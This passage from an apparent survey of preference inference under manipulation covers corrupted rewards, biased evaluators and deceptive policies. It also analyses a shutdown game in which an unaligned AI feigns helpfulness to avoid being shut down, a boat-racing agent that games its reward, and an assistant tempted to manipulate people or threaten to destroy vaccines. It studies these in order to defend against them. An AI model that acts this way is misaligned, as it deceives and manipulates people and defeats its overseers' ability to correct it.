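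People nevertheless judge each other's preferences all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share beliefs, not derived from observation alone, about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational. They call these beliefs normative assumptions. An observer who suspects manipulation also needs such assumptions.

### A new reward or an overridden one

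In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann apply their framework to an agent that can steer a person. They divide the person's possible situations into two copies of the same environment. In the first, the agent leaves her alone and she follows her natural policy. In the second, the agent makes her follow a policy that is optimal for another reward function of the agent's choosing. The observer knows how she behaves in both.

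Suppose Ann works at home if the firm leaves her alone, but comes in every day if it first puts her through a year of team lunches. The observer considers two planners and two reward functions.

| | Her reward is the same either way | Her reward favours the office after the lunches |
|---|---|---|
| She is always rational | Doesn't fit, since she would stay at home after the lunches too | Fits: she has come to like the office |
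| She is rational only if left alone | Fits: she would still be better off at home, but the lunches have overridden this preference | Fits: the lunches control her behaviour, which happens to suit her new tastes |

Three of the four combinations fit everything Ann does, but she is better off in the office under only some of them. Ending the lunches wouldn't show whether she is better off there, since either habit or a real preference could keep her coming in.

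Armstrong and Mindermann use regret to define overriding precisely. An agent overrides a person's reward function if it puts her in a situation where her behaviour scores much lower on that reward function than it could have. When her natural policy is optimal, this regret is the preference gap, which is 8 by Ann's old rewards and zero by her new ones. So the observer can use regret to measure how serious the override is once he has chosen a reward function, but he can't use it to decide which one to choose.

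The test also has no natural baseline. If a person is not fully rational, an agent that doesn't make her fully rational also leaves her with regret, so by this definition it has overridden her reward. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that their framework doesn't capture ideas such as mental integrity and self-determination, which might distinguish leaving a person alone from taking control of her.

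The choice between the two rewards matters most if the observer also has the power to manipulate. Imagine an assistant that wants to serve Ann and gives a probability of only 0.1 to the idea that a reward instilled by the lunches would really be hers. Leaving her alone is worth 20. If office days are worth V in total by the instilled reward, the lunches are worth

0.1V + 0.9 × 12,

which exceeds 20 once V is more than 92, or 9.2 a day. The assistant can choose which reward to instil, so it can look for one that is very easy to satisfy. Even a small doubt about which reward is Ann's can then lead the assistant to change her.

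### Assumptions that could decide

One could assume that a person's reward stays the same whatever others do to her. Ann's natural behaviour then reveals her reward, and her attendance after the lunches is an override. Armstrong and Mindermann lean this way and think any reasonable observer would give the instilled reward a very low probability. This seems right for their more extreme examples, such as drug injections and coercive brain surgery. It is less convincing for lunches, since people often come to like things they have been made to try.

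The opposite assumption is that people are rational throughout, so the new behaviour reveals a new reward. An observer who assumes this can never detect an override, because every successful manipulation looks like a change of taste.

A compromise would be to count a new preference as Ann's if she keeps it after learning how and why the firm produced it. The recruiter could tell her what the lunches were for and see whether she still comes in. This test relies on another normative assumption, that informed preferences are the ones that matter.

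Looking at how a person reaches her decisions can also help. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player, Alice, whose hand loses only if Bob holds the two remaining tens. Bob has played very confidently, and Alice calls, which ends the hand. She may want the money and judge from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and judge from his confidence that he will. The two rewards are exact opposites in this hand, but both lead her to call.

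If Alice were a computer program, an observer could read her code to tell which of two versions she was. One version estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above a half, while the other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below a half. The observer would need to know what the variables stand for, and if Alice were a person, he would have to find their equivalents in her brain. Similarly, if an observer could see that Ann's trips to the office depend on what she expects her manager to do, and not on whether she expects to enjoy the day, he would have some reason to think that she still had her old reward.

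An observer can sometimes do without a full model of the manipulation if he can limit how large its effect could be. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) develops such a method for people who demonstrate a task imperfectly. For each demonstrator, the observer specifies the most that the behaviour could fall short of optimal under the true reward. He finds the set of reward functions consistent with that limit, then intersects the sets from all the demonstrators. The method doesn't depend on why the behaviour falls short, so it could also apply to a manipulated target, with the limit capping the preference gap.

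The cap needs a fixed scale, because otherwise any reward function could satisfy it if scaled down enough. Kim and colleagues therefore require the rewards to be at least 0 and to add up to 1. Suppose an employee can work at home, in the office or in a café, and the choice affects only that day. If the recruiter sees her in the office and assumes that the manager lowers her reward by at most 0.2 a day, then home and the café can each be worth at most 0.2 more than the office, and the office must be worth at least 0.2. If he later sees her in the café at another firm, with the same cap, he can also infer that the office and the café differ by at most 0.2.

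Kim and colleagues prove that a further demonstrator always narrows the set if it spends enough time on actions that nobody has taken before and its cap is low enough. If the demonstrators vary enough, the observer can recover the rewards for which the best policy is optimal, even if no demonstrator comes close to that policy. These results require caps high enough not to exclude the true reward. The recruiter may rule out what the employee really wants if he underestimates the manager's power over her.

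### Ignoring the manipulator

Many observers will not consider manipulation at all. They assume a behavioural model f, such as Boltzmann rationality, although the manipulation map m produced the behaviour. Skalse and Abate work out when a wrong model of this kind does no harm. The observer first has to decide which differences between reward functions matter to him. His model is then robust if

1. whenever f(R₁) = m(R₂), the reward functions R₁ and R₂ differ only in ways that don't matter,
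2. f can explain every policy that m produces, and
3. the model would also have been good enough if it had been true.

Skalse and Abate show that if the third condition holds, the first two hold exactly when m(R) = f(t(R)) for every R, where t changes each reward function only in ways that don't matter. So the manipulated target must behave as some unmanipulated target with equivalent preferences would.

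They also prove that using a wrong model cannot help the observer. If two rewards that differ in an important way lead to the same policy under m, no model f is robust. An observer who ignores a constant map is therefore no better off than one who knows about it.

If an observer assumes Boltzmann rationality and wants to know only which policies are optimal, the condition for robustness is fairly weak. The model is robust if the manipulated target still takes every action sometimes and takes the best actions most often. Suppose Ann would stay at home on 69 per cent of days without interference, but the manager diverts one in five of those days to the office, so she stays at home on only 55 per cent. A recruiter who doesn't know about the manager will think that home beats the office by 0.2 instead of 0.8, but he will still correctly conclude that home is better.

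However, the condition has to hold for every reward function, and this manager violates it. An employee who would naturally stay at home on 60 per cent of days now does so on 48 per cent, so the recruiter wrongly infers that she prefers the office. He makes this mistake about everyone whose natural share of home days is between 50 and 62.5 per cent. These employees have a relatively weak preference, with a reward for home at most 0.51 higher than for the office, so they lose less from the mistake than Ann or Beth would.

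An observer who wants the full ranking of policies can tolerate only one kind of error in the Boltzmann model, a wrong value of β, though it may be wrong by a different factor for each reward function. A manager who distracted his staff, so that they chose less carefully, might cause this error. If he lowered Ann's β from 1 to 0.5, the recruiter would underestimate all her preferences by half but still rank the policies correctly. Diverting home days generally also changes the proportions between an employee's strong and weak preferences, because it shrinks an advantage of 0.8 to about a quarter of its size and an advantage of 2 to less than half.

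Skalse and Abate prove that, apart from trivial cases, a model that assumes optimal behaviour isn't robust to any other map, even if the observer wants to know only which policies are optimal. The model already uses every detail of the behaviour to distinguish rewards whose differences matter, so any change in the behaviour changes the conclusion for some target. For example, a bonus of 1 per office day is enough to make a recruiter who doesn't know about it conclude that Ann prefers the office.

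Ignoring lies about consequences, such as the manager's story about the new train, is also dangerous, because all three standard models lose their guarantee if the observer uses even slightly wrong transition probabilities.

Skalse and Abate then show that, for all three standard models, the inferred reward may not be even approximately right when the observed behaviour is close to what the model predicts. For example, if an employee stays at home on 50.5 per cent of days and a manager moves just over one day in a hundred to the office, the employee's share of days at home falls below 50 per cent and the inferred preference reverses. The behaviour is almost the same, but on their measure, which ignores the scale of rewards, the two preferences are opposites.

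### Corrupted reward channels

An agent that learns from rewards faces the same uncertainty if it doesn't know whether the rewards are genuine. The defences against reward poisoning described earlier relied on knowing the attacker's rule or limits. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) doesn't assume this knowledge, and it also covers accidental corruption. In its model, each state has a true reward and a corruption function, which turns the true reward into the one the agent observes. The true and observed rewards may be equal in most states. But if a house robot's reward sensor short-circuits in the shower, the corruption function for that state returns the maximum reward, whatever the true reward is.

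If any corruption function is possible, the observed rewards give the agent no information about the true rewards. Whenever a reward function fits what the agent sees, its opposite also fits under a different corruption function, so the earlier theorem about regret applies. The robot may suspect that the high reward in the shower is false and bake cakes instead, but the rewards for cakes could be the false ones.

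Everitt and colleagues assume that the designers have made certain states safe from corruption and that the number of corrupt states among the rest is limited. They considered assuming instead that no observed reward differs from the true reward by more than a small amount, but all their examples violate this. In one example, an agent in a boat-racing game collected a high observed reward by circling a lagoon to hit the same targets repeatedly, but it lost every race.

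Limiting the number of corrupt states isn't enough either. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* proves that an agent can suffer nearly the greatest possible regret even if at most two states are corrupt, most states have a decent reward, and the agent can reach any state and stay there. This applies to an agent that maximises the observed reward and, more surprisingly, to a Bayesian agent that knows about corruption and tries to maximise the true reward.

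After exploring, the Bayesian agent settles in the state whose observed reward it takes to be the best sign of a high true reward. The proof constructs a second environment with the same observed rewards, where this state is corrupt and has one of the lowest true rewards, while another corrupt state has the highest. The agent can't tell the two environments apart, so it stays in the bad state forever. This doesn't happen in every set of possible environments, but it shows that an agent can't make up for missing evidence just by taking corruption into account.

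According to Everitt and colleagues, the problem arises because an ordinary learning agent learns about a state's reward only while in that state. If the reward observed there is too high, nothing the agent observes in other states will contradict it. They therefore recommend sources that also provide information about other states. The agent could watch a supervisor who knows the true reward, learn from stories about what people value, or occasionally receive a careful human evaluation of a situation. They consider stories and careful evaluations the safest of these. An agent watching a supervisor can misread her actions in a particular state and conclude that she wants to stay there.

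They also suggest that the agent choose at random among the states that look good enough, instead of going to the one that looks best. If 100 states look good and at most 5 of them are corrupt, a random choice will land in a corrupt state at most 5 per cent of the time. An agent that always chooses the state with the highest observed reward may land in a corrupt state every time.

### Evaluators who must stay near the truth

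An independent source of information can also limit how much a manipulator can get away with. Ghasemi and Crowley (2026), in *Objective Decoupling in Social Reinforcement Learning*, study an agent that gets its rewards from several evaluators, some of whom may be biased. Each evaluator reports the true reward plus a bias and some random noise. Now and then, the agent can compare the reports with a check signal z, such as a safety rule, that doesn't depend on the evaluators. It starts by trusting all of them equally. After each check, it multiplies its trust in an evaluator who reported y by

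exp(−η|y − z|),

where η sets how fast trust changes. It then rescales the trust so that the total is 1, and learns from the trust-weighted average of the reports.

Suppose that the check is right on average and that its typical error is σ. An evaluator who always reports the true reward then differs from the check by σ on average. One whose reports are off by δ on average differs from it by at least δ − σ, since the error of the check can hide at most σ of the bias. To keep up with a truthful evaluator, the biased one therefore needs δ − σ ≤ σ, or

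δ ≤ 2σ.

An evaluator with a larger bias loses influence exponentially. If eight evaluators are biased and two are truthful, the biased ones start with four times as much total trust as the truthful ones. If η = 0.5 and the biased evaluators' reports are, on average, further from the check by 1 than the truthful evaluators' reports, the ratio of biased to truthful trust falls below 1 per cent after 12 checks. A biased majority therefore doesn't prevent the agent from learning the truth, although it defeats methods that rely on the average, the median or agreement among evaluators.

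Ghasemi and Crowley conclude that an adversary has to become practically truthful to survive, but this depends on how accurate the check is. In the well-being app example, the true scores were 8 for home and 2 for the office. If evaluators can bias each score by up to 2σ, they can change the difference by up to 4σ. With σ = 1 they can't close the gap of 6, but with σ = 2 they can reverse it.

The limit may also be too generous to the adversary. If the check's errors are as likely to be too high as too low, any constant bias moves an evaluator further from the check on average. To be off by 2σ without moving further from it, he would have to anticipate the check's errors and report a reward that is wrong in the same direction by twice as much.

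The check also has to cover the things evaluators might lie about. In one experiment, the agent moves around a grid containing a goal, some lava and a harmless patch of "candy". Four fifths of the evaluators say the candy is worth 10, when it is really worth about 0, and that the penalty for lava is 1, when it is really 50. The check covers only the lava, but it exposes these evaluators because they lie about both, and the agent then stops believing them about the candy. Evaluators who lied only about the candy would have passed.

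In a second experiment, with a simulated hopping robot, the agent learned to hop although four fifths of the evaluators penalised movement. According to the paper's list of settings, the check in this test was the true reward itself, which an agent would not normally have. Ghasemi and Crowley say the main limitation of their method is that someone must design the checks by hand. If all the evaluators are biased, the agent can't recover the true reward, because it has no truthful reports to trust.

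## Targets and manipulators who anticipate the observer

So far, the manipulator has used the same map regardless of what the observer learned from it. If he cares what the observer concludes, he has a reason to change the map.

Suppose a manager values each office day at 1 and either brings an employee in every day or leaves her alone. As before, he pays Ann to come in and leaves Beth at home, since bringing Beth in would cost him 20 and gain him only 10. Carol comes in anyway. A recruiter looking for someone to work from home therefore knows that any employee he sees at home is Beth, and hires her away. If losing Beth costs the manager 15, he is better off bringing her in too, at a net cost of 10. All three employees are then in the office. A recruiter who still assumes that the manager leaves Beth at home will think she is Ann or Carol, while one who understands the manager's new policy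 will assign each of the three a probability of one third.

Economists call it pooling when different types behave the same way and so can't be told apart by their behaviour. It works only if there are enough people of the other type to hide among. Suppose two thirds of the staff are like Beth, and the recruiter makes an offer whenever he thinks the odds are better than even. If the manager brought everyone in, the recruiter would make offers to the whole office, and the manager would have wasted his money. In equilibrium, the manager brings in only half of the employees like Beth, so they make up half of the people in the office. The recruiter makes offers to everyone at home and to a third of those in the office. The manager then expects to lose 15 on each employee like Beth wherever she works. If she stays at home, she gets an offer, which costs him 15. Bringing her in costs 10 and leaves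 a one-third chance of an offer, for an expected loss of 10 + 15/3 = 15. The recruiter still identifies half of the employees he is looking for.

The manager's best map depends on how the recruiter will interpret it, so the recruiter can't work out the map first and then invert it. The recruiter has to find a map and an interpretation that are each the best response to the other.

### The shutdown game

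*A Causal Perspective on AI Deception in Games* (Ward, Toni and Belardinelli, 2022) describes a small game of this kind, adapted from a signalling game by the economists Cho and Kreps. An AI is equally likely to be aligned with a human's preferences or unaligned. The AI knows which, but the human doesn't. The AI first chooses whether to help humans, and the human then decides whether to shut it down. The AI is the target, because the human wants to infer its reward, and no third party manipulates it. Each cell of the table gives the AI's payoff first and the human's second.

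| The AI's type and action | Human leaves it on | Human shuts it down |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned, helps | 11, 1 | −9, −1 |
| Aligned, doesn't help | 9, 1 | −11, −1 |
| Unaligned, helps | 9, −1 | −11, 1 |
| Unaligned, doesn't help | 11, −1 | −9, 1 |

If the AI naively helped only when aligned, the human's best response would be to shut it down whenever it didn't help. But an unaligned AI would then get 9 for helping and −9 for not helping, so it would help too. In the resulting equilibrium, both types help and the human never shuts the AI down. Her expected payoff is 0, and she can't improve on it because shutting down an AI that helps would also give her 0 on average. If she could see the AI's type, she would get 1 every time.

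Both types help because shutdown matters much more to the AI than helping does. An unaligned AI gives up 2 by helping and gains 20 by staying on. If staying on were worth only 0.5 to it and being shut down −0.5, instead of 10 and −10, it would gain only 1 in return for the 2 it gives up. It would then refuse to help and accept being shut down, which would reveal its type.

Ward and colleagues use the game to illustrate their definition of an incentive to deceive, which builds on the influence incentives described at the start. At an equilibrium, the AI has an incentive to deceive the human about its type if

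1. it has an incentive to influence her decision,
2. it would have no such incentive if she could see its type, and
3. she would decide differently if she could see its type and the AI kept to the same policy.

The AI in the shutdown game meets all three conditions. Its policy influences the human, because she would shut it down half the time if it helped only when aligned. If she could see its type, she would shut down every unaligned AI whatever it did. It could then no longer influence her, and she would decide differently than she does now.

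The definition doesn't mention beliefs, because it is controversial whether AI systems have any, so it counts some behaviour as deception that many people would not. For example, after seeing the AI help, the human correctly thinks it equally likely to be aligned or unaligned. The AI hasn't given her a false belief, but it has withheld the information she needed. Ward and colleagues intend the definition to be this broad. They call a policy truthful if it leads the other player to act as though she had seen the hidden fact. They prove that, in a two-player game where the first two conditions hold, the AI has an incentive to deceive exactly when its policy isn't truthful. They think this demanding standard suits applications where safety is critical.

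### Targets that hide their own reward

A target may want to mislead observers while still earning most of its reward. *Deceptive Sequential Decision-Making via Regularized Policy Optimization* (Kim, Benvenuti and colleagues, 2025) studies three ways to deceive an adversary who uses inverse reinforcement learning to infer which states the target values most. Diversionary deception leads the adversary to a wrong conclusion, no matter which. Targeted deception leads the adversary to a specific wrong conclusion that the target has chosen. Equivocal deception makes a true and a false explanation seem equally likely.

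Write x(s, a) for the expected number of times the target takes action a in state s, with later steps discounted, and x\* for the same numbers under its natural policy. For diversionary deception, the target maximises

Σ [R(s, a) x(s, a) + κ (x(s, a) − x\*(s, a))²], summed over all states and actions,

where κ is the weight it puts on deception. It thus gets credit for moving away from its natural policy. For targeted deception, it instead pays a penalty for differing from a decoy pattern of behaviour. For equivocal deception, it pays a penalty for visiting its real goals more or less often than some decoy goals. In all three cases, Kim and colleagues also require a minimum number of visits to the real goals.

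They prove that the reward lost through diversionary deception is at most

κ (Σ x\*(s, a)² + 1/(1 − γ)²).

The target can still use its natural policy, which gets no credit for deception, so it deviates only if the credit makes up for the lost reward. The loss is therefore at most κ times the squared distance between the two policies, and the bracket is an upper limit on that distance. By the same argument, the loss from equivocal deception is at most κ times the squared difference between visits to real goals and decoy goals under the natural policy. This loss is zero if the target would have visited both equally often anyway.

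For an illustration, let Ann use diversionary deception with κ = 0.03 and no minimum number of visits.

| Policy | Reward | Squared distance from her natural policy | Reward plus 0.03 × distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home every day | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Alternate | 15.8 | 150 | 20.3 |
| Office every day | 12 | 182 | 17.5 |

She alternates and loses 4.2, which is within the bound of 0.03 × (100 + 100) = 6. A recruiter who thinks she is acting optimally for her own benefit will conclude that alternating is her favourite policy.

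A recruiter who knows how Ann chose her policy will do much better. Carol would lose 4.7 by alternating and Beth would lose 10.5, more than the credit either would get for it, so with the same κ both keep to their natural policies. This gives the separating map from the earlier example, so Ann's attempt to hide her preferences lets an informed recruiter tell her from Beth.

Kim and colleagues tested their methods on a simulated network of five machines, one or two of them real and the rest decoys. The adversary watched the machines defend themselves against attacks, inferred their rewards with one of three standard algorithms and attacked the machine that seemed most important. The results below come from 100 runs with one real machine and an adversary who used a neural network.

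| Deception | Weight κ | Adversary picks the real machine | Reward kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 99 or 100 times | 100% |
| Diversionary | 0.4 | Never | 98.0% |
| Targeted | 0.02 | Never (always the chosen decoy) | 99.95% |
| Equivocal | 50 | 36 times (the chosen decoy 64 times) | 99.99% |

Deception probably reduced reward so little because the decoys' rewards were only 1 per cent of the real machine's, so changing their behaviour lost almost nothing. Ann has no decoys, and she loses 21 per cent of her reward by alternating. Putting more weight on deception didn't always mislead the adversary more. With diversionary deception and a weight of 0.9, he picked the real machine 42 times, about twice as often as by chance. The method moves the target's behaviour away from its natural policy without checking what an observer would infer. The adversary in these tests also never suspected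 deception, and Kim and colleagues leave observers who expect it to future work.

### Hiding by acting at random

A target could also try to hide its reward by acting unpredictably. An older method makes its behaviour as random as possible while keeping its expected reward above a chosen minimum. Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024) proved in *Preserving the Privacy of Reward Functions in MDPs* that this fails against an observer who knows the target's behaviour exactly and assumes the maximal-causal-entropy model. If the minimum is higher than the expected reward of completely random behaviour, the observer recovers the target's true ranking of all policies.

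The reason is that a target that liked randomness and had the same rewards, apart from their scale, would behave exactly this way. For example, Ann would earn 16 by tossing a coin to choose between home and office. If she sets her floor at 17, she will go to the office on 37.5 per cent of days under this method. The recruiter will see that she prefers home but underestimate how much. In experiments by Chirra and colleagues, ten recorded runs were enough for an observer to infer rewards whose best policy was almost as good as the target's own, even when the floor was very low.

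Their alternative is to maximise an "anti-reward", which is high for actions the natural policy avoids, subject to the same kind of floor. With an anti-reward for office days and a floor of 14, Ann can go to the office on 75 per cent of days. The recruiter will then get the direction of her preference wrong as well as its strength.

Suppose all three employees do this, and each keeps 70 per cent of the reward she could have had. Carol's anti-reward favours home days because she would otherwise go to the office. Each employee chooses at random every morning, with Ann going to the office on 75 per cent of days, Carol on 70 per cent and Beth on 30 per cent. A recruiter who knows the method can still tell them apart in principle, but would need to watch for about 860 days to distinguish Ann from Carol with a 5 per cent error rate.

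Chirra and colleagues also tested their method against observers who know that the target is deceiving them. These observers divided the target's behaviour into clusters and inferred a reward from only one, either a random cluster or the one where the target spent the most time. They did worse than observers who used ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. But neither strategy used knowledge of the anti-reward or the floor to infer the true reward, so the tests don't show how well an observer who knows the whole map from reward to behaviour would do.

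### Noticing deception without understanding it

An observer who can't invert the map may still notice that something is wrong. *Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2024) simulates a game in which a sender repeatedly offers a receiver a share of money. If the receiver refuses, neither gets anything. The receiver uses the offers to infer what kind of sender she faces. If the sender wants to keep the money, she can refuse low offers until he raises them. If he makes offers at random, refusing has no effect on later offers, so she should accept every offer.

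A more sophisticated sender exploits this by posing as a random one. He opens with a high offer, which a selfish sender would be very unlikely to make, and then offers little for the rest of the 12 rounds. The receiver never corrects her mistake, because a random sender is as likely to produce this sequence of offers as any other.

The receiver can catch the sender by checking whether his offers look typical of a random sender. With 11 possible offers from 0 to 1, a random sender would follow his first offer with 11 offers of 0.3 or less only about once in 68,000 games. Alon and colleagues give the receiver an alarm for such mismatches and a defensive policy, such as refusing to play on, to use when it goes off. In their simulations, this reduced exploitation and led to more equal outcomes, although the receiver still didn't know what the sender wanted. They warn that an overly sensitive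 alarm would make her suspicious of honest partners.

### What it costs to imitate someone else

Payments tailored to each person give people a reason to imitate those who get better offers. In the London scheme described earlier, the regulator offers drivers 0.9 pounds for a bicycle trip and cyclists nothing. Araldo and colleagues ask whether a cyclist could gain by passing for a driver. The regulator judges people by what they do, so she would have to give up most of her cycling to pass for one.

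Let d be how much the cyclist prefers cycling to the alternatives without a payment, p₀(y) the probability that she cycles if the regulator offers y, and p_r(y) the same probability for the profile she imitates. At a payment of y, imitation costs her

(p₀(y) − p_r(y)) (d + y)

per trip. The first bracket is the share of trips on which she stops cycling, and the second is what each of those trips would have been worth to her.

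In the London data, d is 0.36 pounds and the cyclist naturally cycles on 52 per cent of trips. Drivers and users of public transport cycle on about 4 per cent, so imitating either costs her about 17.5 pence a trip when there is no payment. Posing as someone who liked cycling 2 pounds less than the alternatives would cost her 5.7 pence a trip, because such a person would still cycle on 37 per cent of trips. But the regulator takes longer to tell similar profiles apart, so she would wait longer for a better offer. Imitation costs more as the payment rises, because she forgoes the payment on every trip she doesn't cycle. At a payment of 0.9 pounds, imitating a driver costs her 68 pence a trip.

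Against this, she gains from being offered higher payments. Araldo and colleagues prove that her expected gain on trip t is at most

G √((t − 1) D/2),

where G is how much more an imitator would get from the highest payment than from the lowest, and D measures how much a single trip can tell the regulator about which of the two profiles she is following. If C is the smallest cost of imitation at any of the possible payments, imitation can't pay on any trip with

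t < 1 + (2/D)(C/G)².

For a cyclist imitating a driver in London, C is 0.175 pounds, G about 0.046 and D about 1.12, so this rules out a gain on roughly the first 25 trips. In fact she would never gain, because better offers can bring her at most G, which is less than C. Even if the regulator were certain she was a driver and offered her 0.9 pounds every time, she could collect it only on the 5 per cent of trips on which a driver would cycle. She would be at least 13 pence a trip worse off than if she behaved honestly. Imitation also cost more than it gained in the paper's simulations.

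If the regulator instead asked people what they liked, as much of the earlier research assumed, the cyclist could claim to be a driver, keep cycling and gain about 55 pence a trip. Araldo and colleagues conclude that a regulator who has to learn slowly from behaviour personalises less accurately but is harder to fool.

Their argument covers only people who choose one profile and stick to it. They exclude more elaborate plans because they assume people can't do that much calculation. Someone who imitated a driver until the offers improved, and then started cycling, would collect the higher payment until the regulator noticed the change. The bound doesn't apply to her, so a regulator who relied on it would need to know that such people are rare.

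### A manipulator who wants to learn from the target

A manipulator may also have a reason to leave the target alone, since her natural behaviour could reveal something he wants to know. Ward's proposed solution to his vaccine game uses this idea. In the game, one person's assistant can threaten to destroy all the vaccines unless a second person, the target, keeps her preferences to herself.

Each assistant hears which type the two people say they prefer, then makes either 90 doses of one type or 50 of each. A person with preference θ values 90 doses of type one at 90θ, 90 doses of type two at 90(1 − θ), and 50 of each at 50. She therefore does best with only type one if θ is above 5/9, only type two if θ is below 4/9, and 50 of each in between.

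The paper's abstract doesn't give the payoffs of a threat, so suppose that each person values all the doses, whichever assistant makes them, and that the manipulating assistant's person has a preference of 0.8 and the target has a preference of 0.2. If the target speaks freely, her assistant makes 90 doses of type two, which are worth 18 to the manipulator's person. If she stays silent, her assistant makes 50 of each type, which are worth 50 to him. The threat therefore gains 32 for the manipulator's side.

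Ward suggests giving the assistants a "shared value prior", an assumption that people want similar things. In this game, the assistants assume that the two preferences differ by less than 1/18. If the two people name different types, one preference must be above 1/2 and the other below it, so both are within 1/18 of 1/2. Both preferences are therefore between 4/9 and 5/9, and the assistants can be sure that 50 of each is best for both people.

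Threatening the target into silence can now leave the manipulating assistant's own person worse off. Suppose his preference for type one is 0.52 and the target's is 0.48. If both people speak, each assistant makes 50 doses of each type, which are worth 100 in total to him. If the target stays silent, both assistants hear only that he prefers type one, so each makes 90 doses of it. Those are worth 180 × 0.52 = 93.6 to him, 6.4 less than if both had spoken. If the two people would have named the same type, the threat changes nothing, because the target's assistant would have made that type anyway. The manipulator therefore has no reason to threaten in either case, and the target's assistant learns what she really wants.

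A tolerance of 1/18 makes the conclusion certain. An assistant that only needs to be right on average could allow a larger tolerance. If it considers all pairs of preferences within the tolerance equally likely, and the two people disagree, 50 of each remains the best choice up to a tolerance of 1/6.

The assumption can do harm if it is false. With preferences of 0.8 and 0.2, the assistants would take the disagreement as proof that both people were nearly indifferent and make 50 of each. Each person would have got 72 from her own assistant if it had known her preference. Ward also warns that influencing the target may still be worth more than observing her, and that an assistant that wants information from her may interrogate her, using her as an "information pump".

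Rohin Shah, an AI alignment researcher, objected in a comment on Ward's post that the solution is temporary at best. Once the assistant has learned all it can about the preferences of the person it assists, it no longer needs to observe the target and can start manipulating her. Shah was already wary of building in an assumption that might be false, and thought it particularly bad to do so for a temporary benefit.

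How much this matters in the vaccine game depends on whether the two preferences really differ by less than 1/18, as assumed. If they do, an assistant that knew both exactly could gain less than 5 by changing what the other assistant makes. With preferences of 0.8 and 0.2, it could gain up to 54. So if people do want similar things, the incentive that returns after the learning is over is small, though an assistant that can threaten without losing anything might still act on it.

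In his reply, Ward acknowledged both problems, which his post had already raised, and said he wasn't sure he endorsed the assumption himself. He suggested keeping the assistant uncertain for longer, for example by modelling the person as unsure of her own preferences, or by modelling her preferences as changing over time and between contexts. He still thought an assumption that encourages cooperation was the right type of solution, and said he had found it hard to think of a more robust one.
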